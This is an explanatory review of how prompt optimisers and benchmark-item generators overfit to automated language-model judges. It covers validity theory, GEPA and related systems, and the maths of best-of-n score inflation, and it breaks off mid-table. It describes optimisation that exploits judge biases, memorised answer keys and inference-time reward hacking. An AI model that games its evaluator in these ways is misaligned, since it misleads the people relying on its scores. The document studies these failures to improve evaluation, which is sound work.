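# Overfitting to automated judges in optimised prompts and evaluation items

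## The judge, the thing optimised, and what validity means

An automated judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts in place of a human rater. Developers use automated judges to grade chatbot answers, compare AI systems and filter test questions. They also use judge scores as targets for search. A program edits a prompt, collects the judge's scores for the resulting texts, keeps the edit if the scores went up, and repeats. This procedure raises the judge score more or less by construction, so a higher score does not by itself show that the texts have improved.

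Suppose a developer wants evaluation items (questions for testing an AI system) that show whether a model can tell correlation from causation. One language model, the writer, receives instructions (the item-writing prompt) and a short news passage, and writes a multiple-choice question with an answer key. A second model, the judge, rates the question's quality from 1 to 5. A third model reads the poorly rated questions and the judge's comments, then rewrites the instructions. The writer produces a new batch, the judge rates it, and the program keeps the version of the instructions with the highest average rating. Programs that run such loops, such as GEPA, are called prompt optimisers, and they can go through hundreds of versions without a person reading a single question.

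Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, ran a loop of this kind to produce English questions for American schools. A model drafts a question and criticises its own draft in the role of a hostile reviewer. A commercial automated judge scores the result against more than 100 criteria, and the question passes if its overall score exceeds 0.85. Later prompts include rejected questions with the judge's diagnosis, along with rules from a store of 44,844 that the pipeline extracted from earlier feedback. In the final production run, 97.8% of 9,074 questions passed.

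Chen and colleagues then had three judges from other vendors re-score a sample of 390 questions without seeing the first verdict. Their pass-or-fail verdicts agreed only weakly with the first judge's, with a kappa of about 0.13 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The new judges agreed no better with each other. Kappa tends to be low when nearly everything passes, so the figure doesn't show that any particular judge was wrong. The team also had no student answers, so it could not tell which judge was right.

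People use automated judges anyway because human evaluation is costly, slow and hard to scale, reasons that *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) repeats from the wider literature. Searching for a better prompt adds to the number of outputs that need rating. Two hundred versions of a prompt, each tried on twenty passages, yield 4,000 questions, which would take a human rater 200 hours at three minutes each. Many tasks also have open-ended answers that a simple program cannot check against an answer key, such as a reply to an angry customer that needs to be tactful. Judges accept criteria in ordinary language, and Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps* that this suits them to detecting subtle faults such as mild toxicity or misplaced familiarity. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*,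 accept that this is the attraction but argue that people have adopted judges without enough evidence, including evidence that judges can stand in for people at all.

### What the search changes

A search can rewrite a task prompt, an item-writing prompt (or the items directly), or the judge's own prompt. "Real quality" means something different in each case.

A task prompt is the set of instructions a system follows to do its work. The work might be answering legal questions, as in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), or writing research reports with citations, as in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026). The prompt's real quality is the quality of that work, for example whether the legal answer is correct or whether the cited page supports the sentence. To assess this, a developer needs a reference measure,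 which is an independent measure of the desired quality, such as experts' ratings or records of real use.

Evaluation items are harder to judge because a question's quality depends on how people or models respond to it. Test makers look at an item's difficulty (how many test takers get it wrong) and its discrimination (how well success on the item separates strong test takers from weak ones). *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2026) uses both as outcome measures rather than relying only on surface indicators such as grammaticality. Neither can be read from the question's text, which is usually all a judge is given. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) publishes the rubric for its question judge, under which an unsolvable question must score 1 to 3, ambiguous wording usually means 4 to 7, and only a clear, solvable, relevant and concise question may score 8 to 10. The rubric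 is sensible, but a question could meet all of its criteria even if every model answers it correctly.

Some rubrics score something closer to validity. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026), which audits AI models for hidden biases, has judges score how well each candidate item would measure the intended trait, and keeps only items whose mean score reaches a threshold. These scores are still predictions of how the items will perform.

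When the search rewrites the judge's own prompt, the target is agreement with human ratings. Kleinkop and colleagues tuned judge prompts to reduce the average distance between the judge's score and human annotations of e-commerce conversations. *SPLICE* (2026) tuned a scoring rubric so that the judge ranked chatbot replies as people had ranked them on five criteria. Such searches can reduce agreement with people. Sampling many rubrics and keeping the best one gave a rank correlation that was, on average, 0.049 lower than the hand-written rubric's. Real quality here means agreement with the ratings the developer would want on future cases. That agreement can decline even when the judge stays the same, because users and company policies change. Kleinkop and colleagues call this decline "judge drift".

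### Reliability and validity

The vocabulary in this section comes from educational and psychological testing. The standard reference in that field is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published it jointly since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The *Standards* defines reliability as the consistency of scores across repetitions of a testing procedure. If a judge rates the same question 5 in the morning and 2 in the afternoon, its scores are unreliable.

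Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Strictly, then, a test or a judge can be called valid only with respect to a given interpretation and use. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), described validity as a property of the meaning of the scores. For example, a judge's score might be good evidence that a question is grammatical but poor evidence that it tests causal reasoning.

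Sometimes a test can be checked against a clear criterion. An employer can compare scores on a hiring test with later job performance. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the more common case, where no such criterion exists and the score is supposed to reflect a construct, a postulated attribute such as anxiety. Validating the test then requires several kinds of evidence. Scores should rise where the theory of anxiety predicts a rise, and they should have little relation to social class, for example, if the theory gives no reason to expect one.

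They also warned against assuming that an expert's opinion is better than the test it is meant to check. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as compulsively rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That may be no better a sample of rigidity than the pencil-and-paper test being checked. Human ratings of machine-written text raise the same doubt. Chehbouni and colleagues examined SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The original annotators compared five summaries side by side. Later studies had judges score summaries singly or in pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and some redefined "fluency" or left it undefined. When judge and human scores correlate under those conditions, it is unclear what both are measuring.

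A judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Suppose it gives 5 to any question that comes with a long explanation of the answer and 2 to any question without one. It then rates four questions, two with correct answer keys and two with wrong ones, where one question in each pair has a long explanation. It scores them 5, 2, 5, 2 every time. Its reliability is perfect, but its scores carry no information about which keys are wrong. Averaging a thousand ratings would not help. Messick calls this kind of contamination construct-irrelevant variance and describes it as excess *reliable* variance, because the score responds consistently to something other than what it is meant to measure.

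Systematic error also distorts pass rates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems for failures, gives the formula for the rate a fallible judge will report. Carried over to evaluation items, it becomes

reported pass rate = *a* × *q* + *b* × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the true share of sound items, *a* is the share of sound items that the judge passes and *b* is the share of flawed items that it passes. If half the items are flawed and a lenient judge passes 99% of the sound ones and 95% of the flawed ones, the reported rate is 97%. So a pass rate like the one from the school-question pipeline is compatible with an excellent batch, and equally with a mediocre batch and a soft judge.

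Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured consistency and sensitivity separately for seven judges. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits left the claim as it was, for example by reordering clauses or changing the format. Others made it broader or stronger, by widening the population it covered or deleting a hedge, and three human annotators decided which edits really had that effect. From the verdicts the team computed two probabilities:

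- *S*, the chance that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter;
- *R*, the chance that the verdict changes after an edit that should matter.

The averages were *S* = 0.945 and *R* = 0.319. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict only 21% of the time. A judge that always gave the same rating would score *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, and the paper proves that no value of *S* guarantees a minimum *R*. The edits were deliberately small, and judges may well do better with obvious faults. Still, a developer who checks only that the judge's ratings are stable learns nothing about *R*.

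### How a rising score can mislead

In the example of the developer with the questions about correlation and causation, the search might raise the average judge score on its twenty passages from 3.0 to 4.6 and end with a version of the instructions that produces this item, which the judge rates 5: "Towns that sell more ice cream record more drownings. What best explains this?" The answer in the key is hot weather. At least three quite different things could still have gone wrong.

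The twenty passages may all have been about summer, which led the search to the instruction "look for a seasonal cause". The ice-cream item is good, but when the writer gets a passage on hospital deaths or school budgets, it adds seasonal causes where they don't belong, and the same judge gives those questions 3.1. This is sampling overfitting, in which the gain holds on the examples used in the search but vanishes on new ones, even though the judge scores both correctly.

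Or the instructions may now require a confident paragraph on why each wrong option is tempting. The judge gives higher scores for that paragraph on every passage, old or new. Experts who read the ice-cream item notice that one of the "wrong" options, "more people swim when it is warm", is also correct, and that the paragraph glosses over the problem. They rate the new questions 3.0, the same as the old ones. This is judge overfitting, where the gain persists on new examples under the same judge but disappears under the reference measure. The proxy gap is the difference between the judge score and the reference measure, here 1.5 points.

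Now suppose the developer repairs the options, and the judge and the experts both approve the item. It is clear, correct and on topic, but it is also a stock example from statistics teaching that a language model can answer from memory. If models that answer it correctly do no better than other models on problems where the hidden cause is unfamiliar, the item measures recall, and the judge and the experts are both mistaken about what it measures.

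| Invented outcome | Judge, search passages | Same judge, new passages | Experts, new passages | Does success predict success on unfamiliar cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | unknown |
| Sampling overfitting | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 | unknown |
| Judge overfitting | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 | unknown |
| Measuring the wrong thing | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | no |
| Real gain | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | yes |

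Whether a problem counts as judge overfitting or as measuring the wrong thing depends on the reference measure. If the developer had used models' answers to unfamiliar cases as the reference instead of expert ratings, the problem with the ice-cream item would have shown up as a proxy gap.

In practice, a search can produce both memorisation and improvement. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, the winning prompt contained memorised answer-key content. On 100 tasks kept out of the search, it scored 0.767, compared with 0.731 when the memorised content was removed and 0.684 for the starting prompt. These scores are evidence only about sampling overfitting. The study also re-scored 12 tasks with a held-out judge from a different model family, and the gain was larger (0.129 against 0.069). Twelve tasks is a small sample and a second judge is not yet a reference measure,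 but this check does at least test for judge overfitting.

Judge overfitting is the risk most specific to these loops. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes one route to it as judge circularity, where the same model guides the search and scores the outcome. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes convergence to the judge instead of the task. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity used for control "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (original wording, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, with money supply targets in mind. The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the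 auditing of British universities. In the invented loop, careful explanations may have been a sign of good questions before the search, because careful writers supply both. After the search, every question has such an explanation, so it no longer helps distinguish good questions from bad ones.

A judge can measure the wrong thing even when nothing has been optimised against it, and a better judge may not fix the problem. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip and one of them had the wrong destination. When every agent could read the others' messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554. The fault lay in the judge's instructions, which were to flag any incompatible statement, when the agents were often reporting the mistake by saying that the booking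 named one city and the task another. Three new judges reproduced most of the rise (0.20) when Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value, but the difference was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, when he counted only values that an agent asserted as its own. The three judges agreed well with one another on which values the agents had asserted, but the comparison rests on ten trials of the shared-message condition and has no human labels yet, and later runs gave mixed results.

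Evaluation items can have the same fault. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes a set of supposedly harmful requests, meant to test whether models refuse them, that includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Even if a judge and a human rater agree that a model answered this request, the answer is not evidence that the model is unsafe.

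## How search improves a prompt and writes test items

The first programs that used a language model to search for better prompts relied on scores to guide the search. APE had a model propose many instructions and kept those that scored best. OPRO showed the model its earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better one, and EvoPrompt evolved new prompts from a population of old ones. A score shows which of two prompts did better, but not what was wrong with the worse one, so much of the search can go to edits that address no actual fault.

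### Written criticism as a gradient

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, added a written diagnosis. Their program, ProTeGi, borrows its terms from neural network training, where the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters increases the error fastest, and each training step moves the opposite way. A prompt has no numerical parameters, so ProTeGi uses sentences instead. It gives a language model the current prompt and some examples on which that prompt failed, and asks what in the prompt could have caused the mistakes. The answer serves as the gradient. In a separate call, ProTeGi has a language model rewrite the prompt to remove the fault, which corresponds to the step in the opposite direction.

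Suppose the prompt is "Is this comment hate speech?" and the model wrongly flags angry remarks about a football referee. The criticism might be that the prompt doesn't separate insults to a person from attacks on a group, and the edit would add that distinction. The analogy with gradients is loose because a criticism can be wrong about the cause of the error, whereas a small enough step based on a true gradient is guaranteed to reduce it. ProTeGi therefore generates many criticisms and tests the resulting edits.

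In the experiments, the program wrote four criticisms for each group of four errors, made one edit per criticism and added two paraphrases of each edited prompt. It then sampled eight of the new prompts for each parent and kept the best four overall as parents for the next round. Carrying several candidates forward is called beam search.

Running every candidate on every example would be expensive, so ProTeGi treats the choice as a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandits" in casinos. A gambler with a limited number of pulls wants to find the machines that pay best. Here each prompt is a machine, and a pull means trying the prompt on a few random examples. One of the rules that Pryzant and colleagues describe tries next the prompt *p* with the largest value of

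*Q*(*p*) + *c* √(log *t* / *N*(*p*))

where *Q*(*p*) is the prompt's estimated score so far, *N*(*p*) is the number of examples it has had, *t* counts the steps and *c* sets how strongly to favour prompts with few trials. The budget goes to prompts that look good and to prompts about which little is known.

Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four classification tasks, which were detecting hate speech, false statements, Arabic sarcasm and attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. On average, it beat the starting prompt by 15.3% and an APE-style search that tried the same number of candidates by 3.9%. These figures are probably a little high, because they use the best test result among the prompts left in the final beam, and each test set had only 150 examples.

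All four tasks had human labels, so the experiments used no automated judge. But the algorithm accepts any function that returns a number, and the legal question-answering study from the previous section ran ProTeGi with feedback from automated judges.

### GEPA step by step

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined written criticism with evolutionary search. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, can tune a system with several prompts, such as one for writing a search query and another for answering from the results. It divides the available examples into a set to learn from (LEARN below) and a set for comparing candidates (SELECT below).

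```
pool = [the developer's own prompts], scored on every SELECT example

repeat until the budget runs out:
    p     = a candidate from the Pareto front of the pool
    batch = 3 random examples from LEARN
    run p on batch; collect outputs, scores and written feedback
    q     = p with one prompt rewritten in the light of all this
    run q on the same batch
    if q has a higher mean score than p on batch:
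        score q on every SELECT example and add it to the pool
    occasionally: merge two candidates that improved different prompts

return the candidate with the highest mean score on SELECT
```

In the rewriting step, which makes the search reflective, a model reads the current prompt, the record of what the system did on each example, the scores, and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed rubric criteria. GEPA's standard instruction to this model is to find all "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task and put it into the prompt, together with any strategy that seems to generalise. This makes sense for a system that will handle more of the same task, but it also encourages the model to copy details from three examples. The memorised answer-key content in the deep-research prompt described earlier is the kind of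 information that fits this instruction.

The test on the same three examples is a noisy filter that takes little compute. It saves the larger SELECT set for edits that have shown some promise.

GEPA doesn't always edit the candidate with the best average. It looks for candidates that are best on at least one SELECT example and have no rival that equals or beats them everywhere. These form the Pareto front, a term from economics for the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without losing in another. Take three invented versions of an item-writing prompt, with the judge's ratings on four passages:

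| Version | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.25 |

C ties for the top rating on passage 4, but A does at least as well on every passage and better on two, so GEPA drops C. B stays because nothing else does as well on passage 2. A is best or joint best on three passages and B on two, so the next edit starts from A with probability 3/5 and from B with probability 2/5. A search that always edited A would lose whatever makes B work well on passage 2. Agrawal and colleagues compared search methods on four tasks with a small open model, Qwen3 8B. Choosing from the Pareto front raised the average score by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the leader and 5.1 for beam search.

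Merging applies only to systems with more than one prompt. If one descendant of a candidate has a better search-query prompt and another has a better answering prompt, GEPA can combine the two prompts in one system. The benefit is uncertain. Across six tasks, merging raised scores by about one point with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered them by more than two with Qwen3 8B.

The conference version of *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026), published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), compares GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights rather than its prompt. GEPA scored 6 percentage points higher on average over six tasks and up to 19 points higher on a single task, with as little as a thirty-fifth of the runs. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, by 38% to 32%. The conference version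 also reports that GEPA beat MIPROv2, a prompt optimiser that tunes instructions and worked examples together, by over 10 points. The lead is that large on particular tasks, but it is nearer 7 points in the six-task averages in the 2025 text.

Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, such as a number, a set of documents to retrieve, or a formatting rule to obey. The results are good evidence that GEPA finds better prompts when the score is sound, but much weaker evidence about what it finds when the score comes from a judge.

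### What the judge contributes

When a judge replaces the answer key, its ratings determine which edits join the pool, which candidates get further edits and which prompt is selected at the end. The judge's comments also go to the model that writes the next edit.

The comments account for much of the speed. A rating from 1 to 5 carries at most about 2.3 bits of information, and a program that sees only ratings has to try an edit to find out whether the judge rewards it. A one-line comment can name both the fault and the remedy. In the work of Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score on one task after learning from only 6 runs, and the slowest of the four tasks for which they give this count took 179. (Comparing the candidates on SELECT took many more runs, but those supply scores and no lessons.)

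A reflective search, in which a model makes edits based on the judge's written comments, can adapt to the judge's tastes as easily as it corrects real flaws. Tastes here are features that raise the judge's ratings without making the text better. The editing model receives "Option C is also correct" and "the explanation could be more detailed" in the same form, and following either comment will tend to raise the next rating. The loop has no test to distinguish corrections from tastes. If a judge rewards detail for its own sake, a search guided by ratings alone may take many trials to discover this, while a reflective search can learn it from the first batch of comments.

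A reflective search usually leaves the judge's preference in the prompt as an ordinary sentence, such as "explain every option in detail", so a developer who reads the winning prompt may well spot it. Prompts evolved by random rewording offer fewer such clues.

### Turning the loop round

A developer can use the same search process to write evaluation items by changing the score to measure how good a test the questions make. The search can edit an item, the item-writing prompt, a list of topics, or the entire program that produces the items.

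Here is an invented run of two rounds for the developer who wants questions on correlation and causation. The writer receives a news passage reporting that pupils at schools with a garden score higher in science. The instruction is "Write a multiple-choice question that tests whether the reader can tell correlation from causation", and it yields this seed item:

> Pupils at schools with a garden score higher in science. Does this prove that gardens raise science scores? (A) Yes, because the scores are higher. (B) No, because correlation is not causation. (C) Yes, because gardens are healthy. *Key: B*

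The judge gives it 2 out of 5, with the comment that option B repeats a slogan, so a reader can choose it without thinking about gardens at all. The editing model adds two sentences to the instruction: "Do not use the words 'correlation' or 'causation' in the options. Ask which new finding would count for or against a causal claim." The writer tries again:

> Which finding would most weaken the claim that gardens raise science scores? (A) The schools already scored higher before they built their gardens. (B) Pupils enjoy lessons in the garden. (C) Some of the schools also have a pond. *Key: A*

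This is a much better question, and the judge gives it 4. Its comment this time is that specific figures would make the item more authoritative. The editing model duly adds "Include specific figures in the question and in every option", which produces:

> Pupils at 212 schools with gardens score 8 points higher in science. Which finding would most weaken the claim that gardens raise science scores? (A) The schools already scored 8 points higher before they built their gardens. (B) 74% of pupils enjoy lessons in the garden. (C) Families at these schools earn 30% more than average. *Key: A*

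The judge gives the revised question a 5, but the passage contained none of these figures. In looking for an option with a number in it, the writer has also replaced the harmless pond option with family income, a serious rival explanation, so a strong student could now defend C. GEPA would have kept the edits prompted by both comments because both raised the rating, even though the comment about figures damaged the question and only the one about the slogan improved it.

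### What to reward

An evolutionary search tries to increase a quantity called the fitness signal. This can be a judge's rating, but item writers can also have current models attempt the questions and use the results.

| Signal | How a program can compute it | What it can reward by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Judged quality | A judge rates the item against a rubric | Polish, length and anything else that raises this judge's ratings |
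| Difficulty | Current models answer the item, and many fail | Wrong keys, ambiguous wording, fussy answer formats |
| Separation | Models' accuracies differ widely | Differences in some other skill, such as obeying a format |
| Novelty | The item is unlike older ones, or ranks models in an unexpected order | Strange combinations of requirements, or plain noise |
| Realism | A judge compares the item with records of real use | Surface details that look authentic |

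Difficulty is the most tempting of these and the easiest to get by accident. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit, so the question looks very hard.

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, give definitions that make the problem easy to calculate. Let *v* be the list of accuracies that a group of models achieves on a new set of questions. Then

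- difficulty = 1 − max(*v*), the error rate of the best model;
- separation = the mean distance of the accuracies from their average.

Suppose four models score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on a sound set. Its difficulty is 0.3 and its separation is 0.2. If every answer key in another set is wrong and all four models score 0, that set has difficulty 1 and separation 0. With equal weights, the broken set totals 1.0 and the sound set 0.5. The separation term would need 3.5 times the weight of the difficulty term for the two sets to tie.

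Li and colleagues also reward novelty. They predict each model's accuracy on the new questions from its accuracy on older tests, and define novelty as 1 minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies. High novelty can reveal a real gap in a strong model's knowledge, but it can also mean that the answer keys are wrong at random, because then nothing predicts which models will do well.

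Another approach to novelty ignores the models and looks at the wording. Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, convert each programming problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. If *p* is the distribution of the old problems in this space and *q* that of the new ones, novelty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*D*(*q* ‖ *p*) = ∫ *q*(*x*) log [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)] d*x*

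which is large when the new problems lie where old ones are rare. This is far cheaper than running models on every question. But a problem can be rare because nobody sensible would set it. One of the paper's own examples combines two older exercises and asks for a function that rotates a list while "ensuring" that no three neighbouring numbers add up to more than a threshold. Rotation hardly changes which numbers are neighbours, and the problem doesn't state what the function should do when the threshold is broken.

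Formatting problems can distort measures of both difficulty and separation. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that contained the full task but made a model fail. The resulting prompt mixed trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, into the instructions for AIME-2025. GPT-5 Mini's success rate fell from 76% to 10%, although the mathematics was no harder. The main cause was that the model kept ending its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

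### How working systems check their items

A search that writes test items therefore needs to check that the items are sound without relying on models failing them. The main options so far have been to give the writer information the tested models lack, to run code, and to ask another judge.

AutoBencher takes the first route. A writer model (GPT-4 in the experiments) proposes topics within a field such as history and writes a small set of questions for each. It works from Wikipedia articles for factual questions, and for mathematics it writes Python code whose output becomes the answer key. Using the articles and code, which the tested models don't get, helps keep the answers correct and lets the writer set questions it couldn't answer unaided. The writer then receives the tested models' accuracies and proposes topics likely to be harder, and a final step picks the topics with the best combination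 of novelty, difficulty and separation. To avoid trivia, Li and colleagues allow only topics that count as important, for instance because their Wikipedia pages have enough readers.

The search produced about 4,000 questions in six fields. Compared with human-made benchmarks, the best model's accuracy was 22% lower and model rankings were 27% less correlated with earlier ones. Gemini Pro, otherwise strong in history, did worse than some much smaller models on the Permian extinction and on Fordism. Topic-level findings like these are useful because a person can follow them up with new questions. However, a source document used as a check can support the answer in the key without ruling out that another answer is also correct.

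GETA, another early system, was designed to test models' values. It borrowed from adaptive school exams, which give harder questions to students who answer well. GETA estimates a model's level from its answers so far and generates new items of suitable difficulty.

Programming problems allow a stronger check because a computer can run a proposed solution. Garg and colleagues argue for running code instead of using a judge because a judge may be unable to solve the problems it is supposed to verify. InfoSynth changes a seed problem into easier, similar and harder versions, or combines two problems, and keeps the results that differ most from the problems it already has. The writer model then produces a solution and a set of tests, runs them, and uses any errors to try again. InfoSynth excludes problems whose solutions never pass the generated tests from the final set.

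The team manually checked 100 problems from each of six datasets and found that 96% to 98% had correct solutions and tests that matched the problem statement. They also had a model rewrite the statements to clarify ambiguous cases, such as what to return for an empty list. Most tested models then scored 5% to 15% higher. Part of the apparent difficulty had come from missing information, even though every problem had a solution that passed its tests. When the same model writes the statement, solution and tests, a passing solution is weak evidence that the statement is clear.

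*BenchEvolver* (2026) deals with this by first altering the reference solution of an existing problem, so that the old method no longer suffices, and only then writing a problem statement and tests to fit the new solution. One seed problem is to count the lists that have the same differences between neighbours as a given list, with each entry inside its own bounds. Every such list is the given list with one constant added to every entry, so a solver only has to find the range of constants that all the bounds allow. The evolved problem replaces subtraction with XOR, an operation on binary digits. The permitted constants no longer form a single range, and the solver has to work through the digits.

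The program then compares three results for each new competitive-programming problem. It runs the reference solution, runs a slow but simple solver that a model wrote from the statement alone, and asks a model to predict the sample outputs from the statement. If the results disagree, the program repairs the solution, the solver or the wording, and it discards the problem after three failed repairs. Each target model then gets four attempts at any problem that passes, and the program keeps the problem only if it is harder than its seed and not artificially so.

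With GPT-5.4-mini as the writer, 45 of 65 seeds led to at least one accepted problem, compared with 29 for a version that wrote the statement first. A separate model judged 97.7% of the accepted problems valid, compared with 79.3% for the statement-first version. This comparison is informative because the judge took no part in the search, but it relies on a single model's judgments.

*BenchEvolver* also has unusually thorough human evidence. Six expert competitive programmers reviewed 207 evolved problems alongside their seeds without knowing which were which. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated the evolved problems harder (3.21 against 1.83), more novel (3.10 against 2.21) and slightly clearer (4.83 against 4.45). The clarity rating matters most here because it suggests that the problems are not hard only because they are confusing.

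After further human review of correctness and quality, the team combined 64 evolved problems with 27 difficult originals to make a benchmark called LiveCodeBench-Plus. Eight models solve between 27.5% and 62.6% of it. These scores are low partly because the team removed any problem that the same eight models together solved more than 75% of the time. Better evidence of real difficulty comes from models that had no role in selecting the evolved problems. Before that final filter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.7% on the harder seeds to 23.2% on their evolved versions, and Qwen-3.7-Max fell from 74.4% to 58.6%. These drops differ too much to give a single estimate of how much harder the evolved problems are.

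*MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evolves the program that makes the benchmark. In the inner loop, a set of instructions turns existing problems into new ones, each with code for marking the answers, and two models attempt them. In the outer loop, an AI agent studies the records of past rounds and proposes changes to those instructions. A judge rates every proposal from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including the reliability of the marking code and faithfulness to the original problem, and the top proposal normally takes effect. The judge is therefore predicting which change will lead to good items before any exist. The judge doesn't seem to have been very selective, since the runs applied 20 of 23 proposals for programming and 10 of 12 for mathematics.

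Low scores can make a test look harder than it is. In the first round on programming problems, 121 of the 180 answers failed because of their format, for example because the model had wrapped the answer in explanatory text. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.300 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.258. Once the program required explicit answer markers, the scores rose to 0.948 and 0.591. The problems were too easy, and the formatting failures had hidden both this and a large gap between the models. A search that only maximised difficulty would have selected the faulty version.

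Low scores in a later mathematics round had a different cause. Both models scored zero on one group of problems, and a check against the computed answers showed that the models shared a misconception. It would have been impossible to distinguish these cases using the scores alone. MetaBench-Harness requires the marking code to accept a known correct answer, reject a wrong one and report a malformed one as an error. For mathematics, a program must also reproduce the answer in the key.

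The final items are harder for models outside the loop. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 90% of the original AIME-2024 problems, 82% of those from a version of the system whose instructions never changed, and 32% of those from the full system. The source of the extra difficulty is less clear. The team classified 70% of the evolved mathematics problems and 91% of the programming problems as harder partly because of stricter requirements on the form of the answer. Meeting such requirements is a real skill, but it means that scores on the mathematics problems partly measure how well a model follows format instructions, as well as how well it reasons.

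Chen and colleagues then had another model, Claude Opus 5, check whether each item was a sensible development of its original, tested the intended ability, and had sound marking code. In the last round, 70% of the items passed on all three counts in both subjects, and the rest had at least one serious fault in this model's judgement. In a sample compared with human verdicts, the model's verdicts matched 85% of the time on whether the item made sense and on whether the marking was sound, but only 68% of the time on whether the item tested the intended ability, which is the question closest to validity.

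## Why selecting on an imperfect judge inflates the score

Every search described so far ends by keeping the candidate with the highest score. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and the winner of a large search has usually benefited from both. The winning score is therefore too high on average, even if the judge's errors cancel out across all candidates.

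The effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-*n* selection, in which a program draws *n* candidates independently and keeps the one the judge scores highest. A candidate can be a question or an item-writing prompt.

### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose that a candidate's judge score is

*S* = *V* + *E*

where *V* is its true quality and *E* is the judge's error. Let *V* and *E* be independent, each following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. An average candidate then has quality 0, and about one in six has quality above 1.

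Variances of independent quantities add, so *S* has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.241 on average, so the winner's expected judge score is 3.241 × 1.414 = 4.58. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they also contribute equally to a high score. The winner's expected true quality is therefore 2.29, and the other 2.29 is error. With 10 candidates, the winner's expected score is 2.18 and its expected quality is 1.09.

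Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error are independent and normal with mean 0, a candidate with score *s* has

expected quality = *s* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*E*))

If the judge were more accurate, with an error variance of 0.25, only a fifth of the winning score would be error.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this inflation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. It is also called the optimizer's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) cites Smith and Winkler (2006) for the point that picking the highest estimate leads to overestimation even when each estimate is unbiased.

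A search can still find a better candidate even when it inflates the winner's score. In this example, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 more than doubles both the winner's true quality and the error in its score.

### Scoring the winner again

A cautious developer might have the judge score the winner again on new passages. The more the judge's error repeats on those passages, the less inflation this will expose.

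*E* has two parts, a bias with variance 0.8 and noise with variance 0.2. The bias is the judge's consistent tendency to favour some feature of the candidate, such as confident explanations, and it affects every rating the candidate gets from this judge. The noise is chance variation from the particular run and from the passages used in the search. Each component's expected share of the winning score is proportional to its variance, so the 4.58 consists of 2.29 from quality, 1.83 from bias and 0.46 from noise. In a new round of scoring, new noise that averages zero replaces the noise that helped the winner, but the bias remains, so the same judge gives the winner about 4.13.

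The developer might also try a second judge from another company. Suppose its bias has the same variance as the first judge's and a correlation of 0.5 with it. On average, the second judge then shares half of the first judge's bias towards the winner, which is 0.92, and gives a score of about 3.21.

| Expected value for the winner | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Score during the search | 2.18 | 4.58 |
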